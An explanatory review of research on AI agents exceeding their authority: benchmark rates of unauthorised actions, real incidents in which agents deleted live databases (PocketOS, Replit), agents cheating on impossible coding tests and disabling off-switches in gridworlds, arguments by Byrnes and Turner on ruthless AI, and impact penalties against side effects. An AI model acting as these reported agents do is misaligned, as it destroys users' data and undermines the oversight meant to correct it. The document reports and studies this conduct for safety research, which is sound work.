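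The researchers ran 500 scenarios on four products with six underlying models, in about 7,500 runs. Agents made an unauthorised change, or read a sensitive file without authority, in an average of 10.8% of runs. The rate depended more on the product than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, overstepped in 27.7% of its runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands asks before it continues, whereas the other three are more permissive by default. This caution apparently did little to stop agents from finishing their tasks. They finished 74.8% in OpenHands and 69.9% in Claude Code, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

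In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, the harness made hardly any difference. Rates ranged from 18.1% to 19.7% across the three harnesses, which included OpenHands. The most likely explanation is that permission settings matter more than the choice of harness, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden action available in all three.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether telling an agent what it may do keeps it from overstepping. On 76 scenarios, GLM-4.6 in Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated its scope, but it overstepped in 13 when the researchers deleted only that statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in three scenarios with the statement and 12 without it. Deleting the statement raised GLM-4.6's rate of overstepping by 17.1 percentage points in these scenarios, but by an average of only 2.6 points in the 500-scenario set, where the style of the request,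 the files and the distractions also varied.

The 10.8% may be somewhat too high. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the scoring rules had flagged were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, which was among the five most often flagged in most configurations.

*SNARE* (2026) uses the same definition of an overstep but adapts its scenarios to draw the behaviour out. Across 20 pairings of product and model, the overstep rate was 19.5%, nearly twice the earlier average. The pairings also differed from the earlier ones, so the scenarios may not explain the whole difference.

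### Impossible goals and performance targets

Two benchmarks from 2025 measure more than whether an agent exceeds the authority its user gave it. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 90 tasks that involve operating a computer. They found consistently high rates of "blind goal-directedness", the tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or reliable. An agent can fail this test by continuing with a task it should have recognised as impossible, even if it stays within its authority.

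Smaller models looked safer in this test, but only because they were less capable. Lack of ability could be lowering any of the rates reported in this field, since an agent that gets stuck before it reaches the vase scores as well as one that walks round it. A low rate from a weak model is therefore not good evidence that the model is careful.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) measures how often models under pressure to hit a performance target break an ethical, legal or safety constraint to do so. Rates for the 12 models ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most were 25% or higher. Each scenario has two versions. One orders the agent to achieve the outcome, and the other only ties its performance to that outcome. An agent that breaks a rule in the first version may be following orders too literally, while in the second it finds the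 violation for itself, so a single rate for both versions combines two different behaviours.

### Why the rates differ

| Source | What counts as a failure | Where the tasks come from | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | An action that the user's instruction did not cover, harmful or not | 44 documented failures and 242 variations on them | 19.2% of runs |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Any change outside a list of permitted changes | Office tasks with a built-in trap | 15.2% of runs |
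| Chen and colleagues | A finished task plus one particular harm | Tasks on which weaker agents had already caused that harm | 58.2% of runs |
| Qu and colleagues | An unauthorised change, or reading a sensitive file without authority | Coding scenarios with traps that a careful agent can avoid | 10.8% of runs |
| *SNARE* | The same | Scenarios adapted to draw out overstepping | 19.5% of runs |
| Shayegani and colleagues | Pursuing a goal regardless of feasibility, safety or reliability | 90 computer tasks in three patterns | "Consistently high" |
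| *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* | Breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint to reach a target | Scenarios that order an outcome or reward it | 0.0% to 62.8%, by model |
| Lia and Dipta | Trying to change something in an app that the task did not require | The same tasks with and without a planted cue | 0.5% without the cue, 24.5% with it |

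The same action can count as a failure in one row but not in another. Suppose an agent answers a customer's email and also adds a polite comment to the internal ticket. SABench counts the comment as a failure because it is not on the list of permitted changes. AuthorizationBench would count it only if the contract for that task named it. The benchmark of harmful success would not count it, because nothing was lost.

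The models also differ, as does how much each agent could do before a person or a permission setting stopped it. So the rates of 10.8% for coding agents and 15.2% for office assistants don't show that coding agents are less likely to overstep. Comparisons within one benchmark, such as the one between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 on identical office tasks, are much more reliable.

### From tempting tasks to ordinary use

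None of these benchmarks measures how often an agent oversteps in everyday use. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests, of which 100 contain something that might lead it to overstep, and it does so on 20 of those and none of the others. A benchmark built from those 100 requests would correctly report a rate of 20%, but the user would see an overstep in 0.2% of all requests. Researchers have good reason to concentrate on the 100, since they would otherwise need thousands of uneventful runs to see a few failures.

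Lia and Dipta provide the best evidence on how much the choice of tasks matters, because they changed only the surroundings of each task. They took 618 tasks from an existing benchmark of simulated apps and made several versions of each, all with the same instruction and the same correct result. In the version without a planted hazard, 16 models tried in an average of 0.5% of runs to change something in an app that the task did not require. When they planted a text that called for such a change, the rate rose to 24.5%. Another version combined four hazards, including an instruction from somebody with no authority over the task and an error message that hid whether an action had worked. With these hazards, irreversible effects outside the task rose from 1.5% of runs to 20.0%.

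The rate in ordinary use then depends on how often real work contains such a cue, which none of these papers measures. Combining the figures from the two versions gives an overall rate of about 0.7% if 1% of requests contain one, 2.9% if 10% do, and 12.5% if half do. Even the 0.5% may be too low for real life, because test environments tend to contain little beyond what the task needs, whereas a real mailbox is full of other people's requests.

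Even a low rate of overstepping would matter over many tasks. If an agent oversteps in 0.5% of tasks and the tasks are independent, someone who gives it 200 tasks has a 63% chance of at least one overstep.

Records of real incidents don't show how often agents overstep either. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 documented incidents and found that in 261 of them the agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. The researchers warn that their counts reflect what people reported, not how common each failure is. Such collections leave out the tasks that went well. Their category is also broader than overreach by an autonomous agent. In 170 of the 261 incidents a person was involved at every step, as when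 an image editor lightened a student's skin after she asked for a more professional photograph.

### The PocketOS database

The collection does show how bad a single overstep can be. In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, according to its founder, Jer Crane, who posted about it on the social network X. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus as the underlying model. Qu and colleagues describe the task as a migration, which means moving a system from one setup to another. During this work the agent issued the command that deleted the database, and the command ran without a confirmation prompt. The backups were lost too because they were on the same storage volume.

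The deletion took about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues list it as a case in which people had no meaningful chance to step in, which was Wiener's worry about fast machines. An ordinary precaution might have limited the loss, such as a confirmation step, backups stored elsewhere or an agent without permission to delete live data. The company's founder is an interested party, so his account can't settle how much of the blame belongs to the model and how much to the arrangements around it.

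An explicit prohibition may not stop an agent from overstepping. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a founder's live database, losing more than 1,200 records, although he had repeatedly told it to make no changes.

Developers have seen this problem in their own systems too. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

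## Would a system that understood the request still do harm?

The robot's only guidance was a numerical reward for delivering the box. Today's coding agents and office assistants take instructions in ordinary English and usually interpret them well. This strengthens the old objection that a system clever enough to be dangerous would surely know that nobody wanted the vase broken.

### The common-sense objection

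In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker considers an AI that drowns a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level, and another that puts everyone on a dopamine drip to maximise happiness. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also assume a machine that can rewire brains yet is "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding". In Pinker's view, engineers can't forget to install the ability to interpret what a speaker means, or to balance conflicting goals, because those abilities are what intelligence is.

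The usual reply is that a system can know what people want without caring about it. *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, a page in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, describes an AI that only wants to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. It may understand how much people value happiness and still ignore it. This isn't a factual mistake, because the AI's only goal is to make cubes.

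Pinker accepts this distinction earlier in the same essay, where he writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". He uses it to argue that a clever machine need not want power, but the same reasoning implies that it need not want to spare the vase either.

Suppose the robot also predicts how likely its owner is to be upset about the vase, and its objective subtracts that probability multiplied by a weight. At a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that estimates the chance at 50% takes the clean route if the weight exceeds about 0.31. A robot that correctly estimates it at 99% needs a weight of only about 0.16. Better understanding therefore helps if the objective gives the owner's feelings some weight, but if the weight is zero, the robot breaks the vase however well it understands her.

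The reply also has a weakness, because it depends on the stipulation that the AI wants cubes. Developers train language models to follow instructions as people mean them, so they are trying to connect understanding to action. Experiments can test how well they have succeeded. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, reports that models ask less often when acting than their own judgements suggest they should. The coding models that passed impossible tests also had instructions to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the description. Ignorance of what people want doesn't seem to be the main problem in either case.

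Pinker's point about testing is partly right. OpenAI reportedly withheld a model after it acted outside its authorised scope in internal tests. But people also give agents access before anyone knows how the agents will use it, as the deletion at PocketOS showed.

### Byrnes's argument for ruthlessness

The titanium-cube story shows at most that a ruthless superintelligence is possible. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI that would work somewhat like a brain, argued in February 2026 that developers will build one by default unless somebody invents a way to avoid it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), he starts from the fact that a clod of earth never accomplishes anything impressive. If an AI founded innovative companies or invented new sciences, there would have to be a reason it kept finding actions that worked, since random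 actions almost never would. Byrnes thinks there are only two practical explanations.

One reason Byrnes gives is consequentialism, by which he means that the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and search-based planning produce this kind of AI because they are designed to find the actions that score highest. No step in the procedure refers to what the programmer had in mind. Byrnes says these methods therefore turn mild objectives into harsh ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to maximise the probability that the human is happy, perhaps by forcibly drugging them, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

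The other explanation is imitation. Developers can train an AI to predict what a skilled person would do and then have it do that. Byrnes believes that today's language models get nearly all their abilities by imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless, so he exempts these models from the argument.

People look like a counterexample to the first half of the argument, since Byrnes thinks human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and search. He answers that evolution gave people social instincts and that nobody knows how to write an equivalent reward function. If he is right about brains, reinforcement learning and search don't inevitably produce ruthlessness, and whether they do depends on the reward function.

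The exemption for language models does not reassure Byrnes much about the future. He asks readers to imagine sealing millions of them in a virtual world for thousands of years, and to consider whether they would make the kind of progress that human civilisation has made. To accumulate knowledge, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that only selecting ideas by their results could do this reliably, and that centuries of such selection would dilute what the models had learned from people. He concludes that either imitative models will never become superintelligent and another kind of AI will, or developers will make them consequentialist.

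A commenter objected that people invent things without becoming ruthless, so a good enough imitation of people should be able to do the same. Byrnes replied that language models are good at imitating a person as they were before a month of study or as they are after it, but not at imitating the learning in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to an entirely new subject. The disagreement depends on this limit, which Byrnes mostly asserts rather than demonstrates, and nobody has run the sealed-world experiment.

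Critics also point out that trained systems don't literally maximise their reward. Byrnes answers that ruthless agents can make mistakes, have inconsistent preferences or want something other than the reward. They are ruthless because they don't care about people for their own sake. An AI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips.

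This answer preserves Byrnes's conclusion but weakens his argument. If the agent need not be a maximiser, the fact that these methods aim at a maximum no longer shows that it will lack concern for people. Byrnes then needs to explain separately which desires training produces. He suggests that an AI rewarded whenever its supervisor smiles will probably learn to want smiles, because that goal is easier to learn than kindness and matches the reward more closely. This is a plausible prediction about how training works, but others who have thought about training disagree.

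### What does a reward do?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training will not usually produce a reward optimiser. He defines this as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

In Turner's example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as those for recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The AI later learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training never strengthened any thoughts about pressing it. An AI that had come to care about clearing rubbish would avoid the button, since pressing it might make the AI care about something else.

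A common counterargument is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal is always the only red object in the room, the same training also favours agents that go to red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their aim in life. Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward, but Turner thinks the conditions of those proofs don't hold in the real world. For instance, an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

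In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust an agent's tendencies directly from its rewards, without searching a model of the world for good plans. Byrnes worries mainly about agents that do search. The two arguments therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, and Turner's applies more directly to language models, which developers commonly train with the kind of method he describes. But he conceded in 2022 that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Such a model already has a concept of reward, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

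Even if Turner is entirely right, the robot may still break the vase. Suppose it walks straight through the vase, delivers the box and gets its reward. Training then strengthens that behaviour. The robot may come to care about delivering boxes rather than reward, but it has learned nothing about vases. Turner's argument gives us reason to think an AI is less likely to take control of its own reward, and to doubt that we can infer an agent's goals from its reward function. But it doesn't show that the agent will care about anything the reward left out.

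### Does more reinforcement learning weaken the exemption?

Developers first train language models to predict text, most of it written by people. They then use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as coding and mathematics. Byrnes defends his exemption in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. He estimates that even if reinforcement learning took half the computing power used in training, it might supply only 0.01% of the information, because a model learns something from every word it predicts but little from a whole attempt at a task. He also points out that models still write out their reasoning in fairly readable language, although the reward doesn't usually require it.

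Byrnes also invents an example of a hard task in which imitation raises the chance of success from practically nothing to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it from 0.1% to 90%. If we count how many times the chance doubles, imitation contributes 322 doublings, or bits, and reinforcement learning about 10.

But ten bits could be enough to turn a shortcut that a model takes once in 1,000 attempts into one that it takes nine times in ten. A commenter similarly objects that a model's goals may take very little information to specify and still matter far more for safety than all the facts it learned from text. Byrnes largely agrees. He thinks reinforcement learning dilutes the niceness that models pick up from people, and he considers it a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of it has already caused obvious problems.

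How quickly the dilution happens depends on what the training rewards. Suppose a model works carefully in 95% of its attempts and carelessly in 5%. Careful attempts pass an automatic check 80% of the time and careless ones 90%, because they run out of time less often. By the same method as in the earlier cheating calculation, the model is careless in half its attempts after 25 rounds and in 95% after 50. More reinforcement learning therefore weakens the exemption only where the ruthless option scores better, even if the difference is slight.

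### Hot messes

Byrnes and Turner both discuss the goals a trained agent develops, but an agent can also do damage without consistently pursuing any goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the error in AI systems is consistent and how much is random. It splits the error into squared bias, which reflects how far the average result is from the right one, and variance, which reflects how much the results differ from one another. The paper calls the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence".

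Suppose a manager asks an agent to order 100 chairs and runs the same request four times.

| Chairs ordered in each run | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 100, 120, 100, 120 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

The agent in the first row behaves as though it wanted 110 chairs, while the agent in the second row aims at the right number on average but keeps missing it.

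Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was random. This was partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But when the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, a substantially larger share of the error was random in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

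Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the errors stayed as random or became more so, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models of various sizes to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, which suggests that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

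Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence against part of Byrnes's picture, in which capable AI pursues its aims competently over long periods. It is weaker evidence about the vase example, because the researchers believe the objectives in their tasks were essentially correct. They expect the bias caused by a badly specified objective to make up most of the error as models improve and their other errors shrink. The robot in the vase example already has no variance, because it breaks the vase every time.

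Something similar may happen with coding agents. Hägele and colleagues used the ordinary version of SWE-bench, but on the impossible version with one changed test, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks. Errors that frequent can't be mostly random. If an agent misbehaves with probability p on each attempt at a task, and the right score for misbehaviour is 0, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is then 1 − p. With an average rate of 76% across tasks, it is at most 24%.

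### Single-minded or careless?

An agent that oversteps its authority may be single-minded or careless. A single-minded agent oversteps because doing so helps with the task and it gives the limits too little weight, whereas a careless agent would have respected the limits if it had paid attention to them. These two explanations lead to different predictions.

| What to observe | If agents are single-minded | If agents are careless |
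|---|---|---|
| Where oversteps occur | Where they help to finish the task or raise the score | Where instructions are unclear or distractions are common, even if overstepping doesn't help |
| More time to reason | No fall, or a rise as agents find more shortcuts | A fall, if agents use the time to check what they may do |
| An easy permitted route to success | A sharp fall | Little change |
| The same task repeated | Usually the same overstep | Varying results |

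Cheating on impossible coding tasks looks single-minded. A model doesn't carelessly write an object that counts as equal to any text, and such an object is useful only for passing the tests. GPT-5 also cheated far less once it could end a task by asking for a human, as we would expect if it had cheated mainly because it had no other way to finish. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating changed much less, so this explanation may not cover every model.

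Overreach in office work looks more careless. In the experiment by Lia and Dipta, agents rarely attempted changes that the task didn't require until the researchers planted text calling for one. That text didn't make the change any more useful for the original task. On the office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, unauthorised changes were most common when the request was ambiguous. But guessing saves the step of asking, so a single-minded agent would also have a reason to guess.

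The agent that archived Emily's emails when she had asked only for suggestions doesn't quite fit either description. Archiving them did nothing to improve the list she wanted. The agent may have treated her request as the first step of a larger job and carried on. *MasDrift* (2026) tests for this tendency with 600 tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. In each task, the user lets the agent prepare an action but reserves the right to carry it out, and the agent's tools allow both. The tasks contain no planted text telling the agent to go further, so the only pressure is the ordinary tendency to finish the workflow. They also include irrelevant tools. Misuse mostly of the tools that would complete the workflow would suggest that agents were trying to finish the job, while equal misuse of the irrelevant ones would suggest carelessness.

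In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped about as often when they finished the job as when they failed. This is only weak evidence that overstepping doesn't help agents finish, because every task had a permitted route to success and agents completed about 92% of the runs, which left little room for overstepping to help.

*ScopeBench* (2026), a set of security tasks, makes every agent choose between reaching the goal and staying within its limits. The rate at which agents overstep in these tasks is therefore an upper bound on how often the same agents would overstep if they also had a permitted route. *ScopeBench* also notes that an agent that stays within its limits and fails may have declined to cross them, been confused by the extra instructions, or been unable to do the task.

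More reasoning did not noticeably reduce overstepping in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. The difference was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about two percentage points either way, treating the roughly 3,400 runs at each level of effort as independent. This is evidence against a large benefit from extra reasoning, and so against the simplest version of the carelessness reading. But Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets reduced incoherence only slightly, and not at all for Sonnet 4. An agent might also spend the extra effort on the task and none on considering what the user permitted. A single-minded agent would do this, and one that had forgotten the limits might too.

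Repeating the same task would be more informative, but Zhang and colleagues ran each task only once in each configuration. Their overall rate of 19.2% could equally come from agents that have a 19.2% chance of overstepping on every task, which would make error-incoherence about 81%, or from agents that always overstep on 19.2% of tasks and never on the others, which would make it zero. Even with repeated runs, consistent overstepping could still be carelessness, for example if an agent always guesses which email the user meant.

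A better experiment would run each task many times in two versions, with the same instruction and the same forbidden action, but the action would save the agent several steps in only one of them. If agents took the forbidden action in 20% of runs when it saved steps and 2% when it didn't, single-mindedness would be the better explanation, while equal rates would favour carelessness. Such pairs should be feasible, because Zhang and colleagues already make new tasks by changing one feature of an existing task while keeping the structure of its limits.

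For now, the evidence favours single-minded pursuit as the explanation for elaborate cheating on impossible tests, but it doesn't settle what causes most everyday overreach. The cause affects which safeguards work. Hägele and colleagues showed that averaging several attempts at a question reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts but doesn't change bias. A company could therefore reduce random mistakes by comparing several independent plans before an agent acts, but this won't catch a forbidden shortcut that all the plans share. The comparison has to come before the action because some actions, such as deleting a database, may be impossible to undo.

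### Why a confession is weak evidence

After an incident like the one at PocketOS, people naturally ask the agent why it did it, and the agent may reply that it ignored the rules because it was determined to finish. A language model generates this answer as it does any other text, as a plausible continuation of the conversation, even though it sounds like direct testimony. The conversation now contains a record of the damage and an angry question that presupposes guilt. Human writing includes many apologies that fit such a situation, and a different model given the same record could write an equally convincing confession to something it never did.

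The agent also has no reliable way to look up its motive. The record contains its commands but not the computations that led to them, so it may be reconstructing its motive much as an outsider would. Its explanation may also change each time it is asked. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

Suppose a single-minded agent would confess to ignoring the rules in 90% of cases and a careless one in 80%, because both have learned to apologise. If we thought beforehand that the agent was equally likely to be single-minded or careless, its confession should raise our estimate that it was single-minded only from 50% to 53%.

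Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted is somewhat better evidence, because it could have influenced the action. But a phrase like "to get a higher score" could express a goal or just loosely describe the task. Investigators can learn more by restoring the system from a copy and rerunning the task, first unchanged and then with the shortcut made useless.

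## Can harmful side effects be penalised in general?

The designer penalised breaking the vase and then cutting the cable, but she still lost the seedlings because she didn't know they were there. An impact measure is a single penalty for any change to the world, meant to save her from listing everything the robot might damage. It gives the robot a reason to go round the seedlings even if nobody has mentioned them. The robot has this reason even if it doesn't care about the owner's wishes, because the penalty lowers its own score.

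In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) write the robot's total reward for each step as:

r(s, a) − β × d(s′; b)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the resulting state. The number d measures how far s′ is from a baseline state b, and the weight β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The designer has to choose b and d as well as β. A bad choice of either b or d can give the robot a reason to do harm that it would not have done without the penalty.

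### Comparing the world with how it started

The simplest penalty takes the starting state as its baseline and counts everything that has changed. A robot that moves a chair and breaks a vase is penalised for two changes, even though only the chair can be put back as it was. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli make the same point in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), where they note that a penalty on the amount of change does not distinguish moving a box from wedging it permanently in a corner.

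Using the starting state as the baseline causes a different problem, because the world also changes without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid containing a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and can get there just as fast without touching the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore it, so a robot judged against the starting state may be penalised. It avoids the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. An office assistant with the same penalty might delete new emails because the inbox was emptier when it started work.

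### Comparing it with doing nothing

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that state too, so the robot has no reason to interfere.

This baseline fails when the task is to prevent something. In another grid, a vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end, and the robot earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. If the penalty is 2 points per step and 15 steps remain, a robot that leaves the vase safe loses 30 of its 50 points. The robot scores higher if it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Similarly, a robot rewarded for building a car could collect the reward and then take the car apart.

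The stepwise inaction baseline is what would happen if the robot did nothing on the current step, given everything it has done so far. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the robot receives no further penalty for having saved it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline, partly because it avoids penalising the agent repeatedly for one action.

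A simple stepwise comparison misses delayed damage. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the robot had stood still on that step, so the robot is never penalised. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two projected futures for each action, one in which the robot acts and then stands idle, and one in which it stands idle throughout. This detects the damage to the vase, but it requires a way to predict how the world will change if the robot leaves it alone.

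Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. If the robot is driving along a winding road, doing nothing for a moment means a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the robot is not penalised for spilling it while driving safely. The stepwise baseline also gives the robot no reason to clean up after itself. If it knocks over a bin, the fallen bin becomes part of the next baseline, and standing it up again counts as another change.

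### Counting the states that are out of reach

Whether the robot can still get back to the baseline is a better measure of difference than the number of changes. But a penalty based only on this is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because either makes the return impossible.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which considers every state the robot could have reached and not only the baseline:

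d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s′; x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of states in it, and Σₓ is the sum over every state x in S. R(b; x) is how reachable x is from the baseline, and R(s′; x) is how reachable it is from the state the robot has produced. Reachability runs from 0 to 1. In the simplest version it is the highest chance of ever getting to x, while a discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach. The max sets any negative result to zero, so the robot is penalised for making states harder to reach but not rewarded for making others easier to reach.

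Suppose the robot can stand in ten places, and the vase, the cable and the seedlings can each be whole or permanently ruined. There are 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 states, and at first the robot can reach all of them. Breaking the vase puts 40 of them out of reach, so d is 40/80, or 0.5. If the robot ruins only the cable or only the seedlings instead, d is also 0.5.

When the clean route was the only alternative and the discount factor was 0.9, the robot avoided breaking the vase once the penalty for doing so exceeded 0.154. With relative reachability and a stepwise baseline, any β above about 0.31 is therefore enough to protect the vase. The same setting also protects the cable and the seedlings, so the robot takes the clean route without a list of forbidden changes.

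The designer no longer has to say what is valuable, but she still has to include the seedlings in the robot's description of the world. If that description records only the robot's position, the vase and the cable, there are 40 states, and crushing the seedlings makes none of them unreachable.

The direction of the penalty matters too. Amodei and colleagues had considered penalising empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over its future surroundings. They warned that a robot might then destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. In the example above, breaking the vase halves the number of states the robot can bring about. A penalty on empowerment would reward the robot for that loss, while relative reachability would penalise it.

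### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

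SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward for action a in state s, and R_AUP(s, a) is the reward after the penalty. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. Each i is one of the extra goals, called auxiliary goals, and Σᵢ sums over all of them. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so gains and losses both add to the penalty. SCALE keeps the penalty from depending on the size of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the penalty's weight, as β did.

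Suppose there are three auxiliary goals: keeping flowers fresh in the vase, keeping the floor clean and keeping the battery charged. If the robot does nothing, it could earn 10 points from each. If it breaks the vase, it could earn 0, 9 and 10. The penalty is 10 + 1 + 0 = 11 and the scale is 30. With λ at 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, the robot loses 0.67 × 11/30, or about 0.25, for breaking the vase. That is more than the 0.154 needed to make it go round the vase.

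In the experiments, the method worked even though a program created the auxiliary goals by giving every state a random reward. Turner and colleagues explain this by noting that many goals depend on the same things. For example, damaged factory equipment makes it harder to make almost any product. Protecting the ability to pursue arbitrary goals may therefore also protect the ability to pursue the goal the designer should have written down. They reason that if goals were unrelated, the computer would have had to generate an enormous number before one resembled "avoid side effects", but five were enough.

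Penalising gains as well as losses addresses the problem of the off-switch. A robot that is about to be shut down can greatly improve its prospects for nearly every goal by disabling the switch. Attainable utility preservation penalises that gain, while a measure that counts only losses does not. With the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it covered changes in either direction. They also noted that a penalty on gains can discourage desirable improvements.

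### Tests on small grids

Krakovna and colleagues tried many combinations of baseline and measure in the sushi and vase grids and in the box grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. As in the original suite, a score hidden from the agent measured how well it did what the designer wanted. They scaled this score so that 1 was the best possible result and 0 was the harmful behaviour.

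In the box grid, an agent with no penalty scored 0 because it pushed the box into the corner. Penalties based on relative reachability or attainable utility raised the score to nearly 1 with every baseline. A penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state left the score at 0, because the agent couldn't get back to exactly the same state after pushing the box in either direction.

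The agents with no penalty already scored 0.8 in the sushi grid and 0.98 in the vase grid, so these two grids mainly test whether a penalty makes behaviour worse, and it often did. With the starting state as the baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility lowered the sushi score to 0. Several combinations with the inaction baseline lowered the vase score to 0. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well in all three grids.

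Two features of the experiment made the penalties work better. The researchers tried eight values of β for each penalty in each grid and kept the one that gave the best hidden score. A designer could do this only if she already knew how to measure the damage. The researchers also gave each agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five grids. The agent earned 1 point for its task and lost 2 points on a hidden score if it caused the side effect. The researchers also replaced one design choice at a time to see which ones mattered.

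| Agent | Box left out of the corner | Person not bumped into | Off-switch left alone | Rescued vase not put back | Another object's movement not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
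| The same, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, penalising only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, without a model of the world | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The full method passed all five tests, but Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass them too if it had the same baseline and also penalised gains. The table is therefore better evidence for those design choices than for replacing states with goals.

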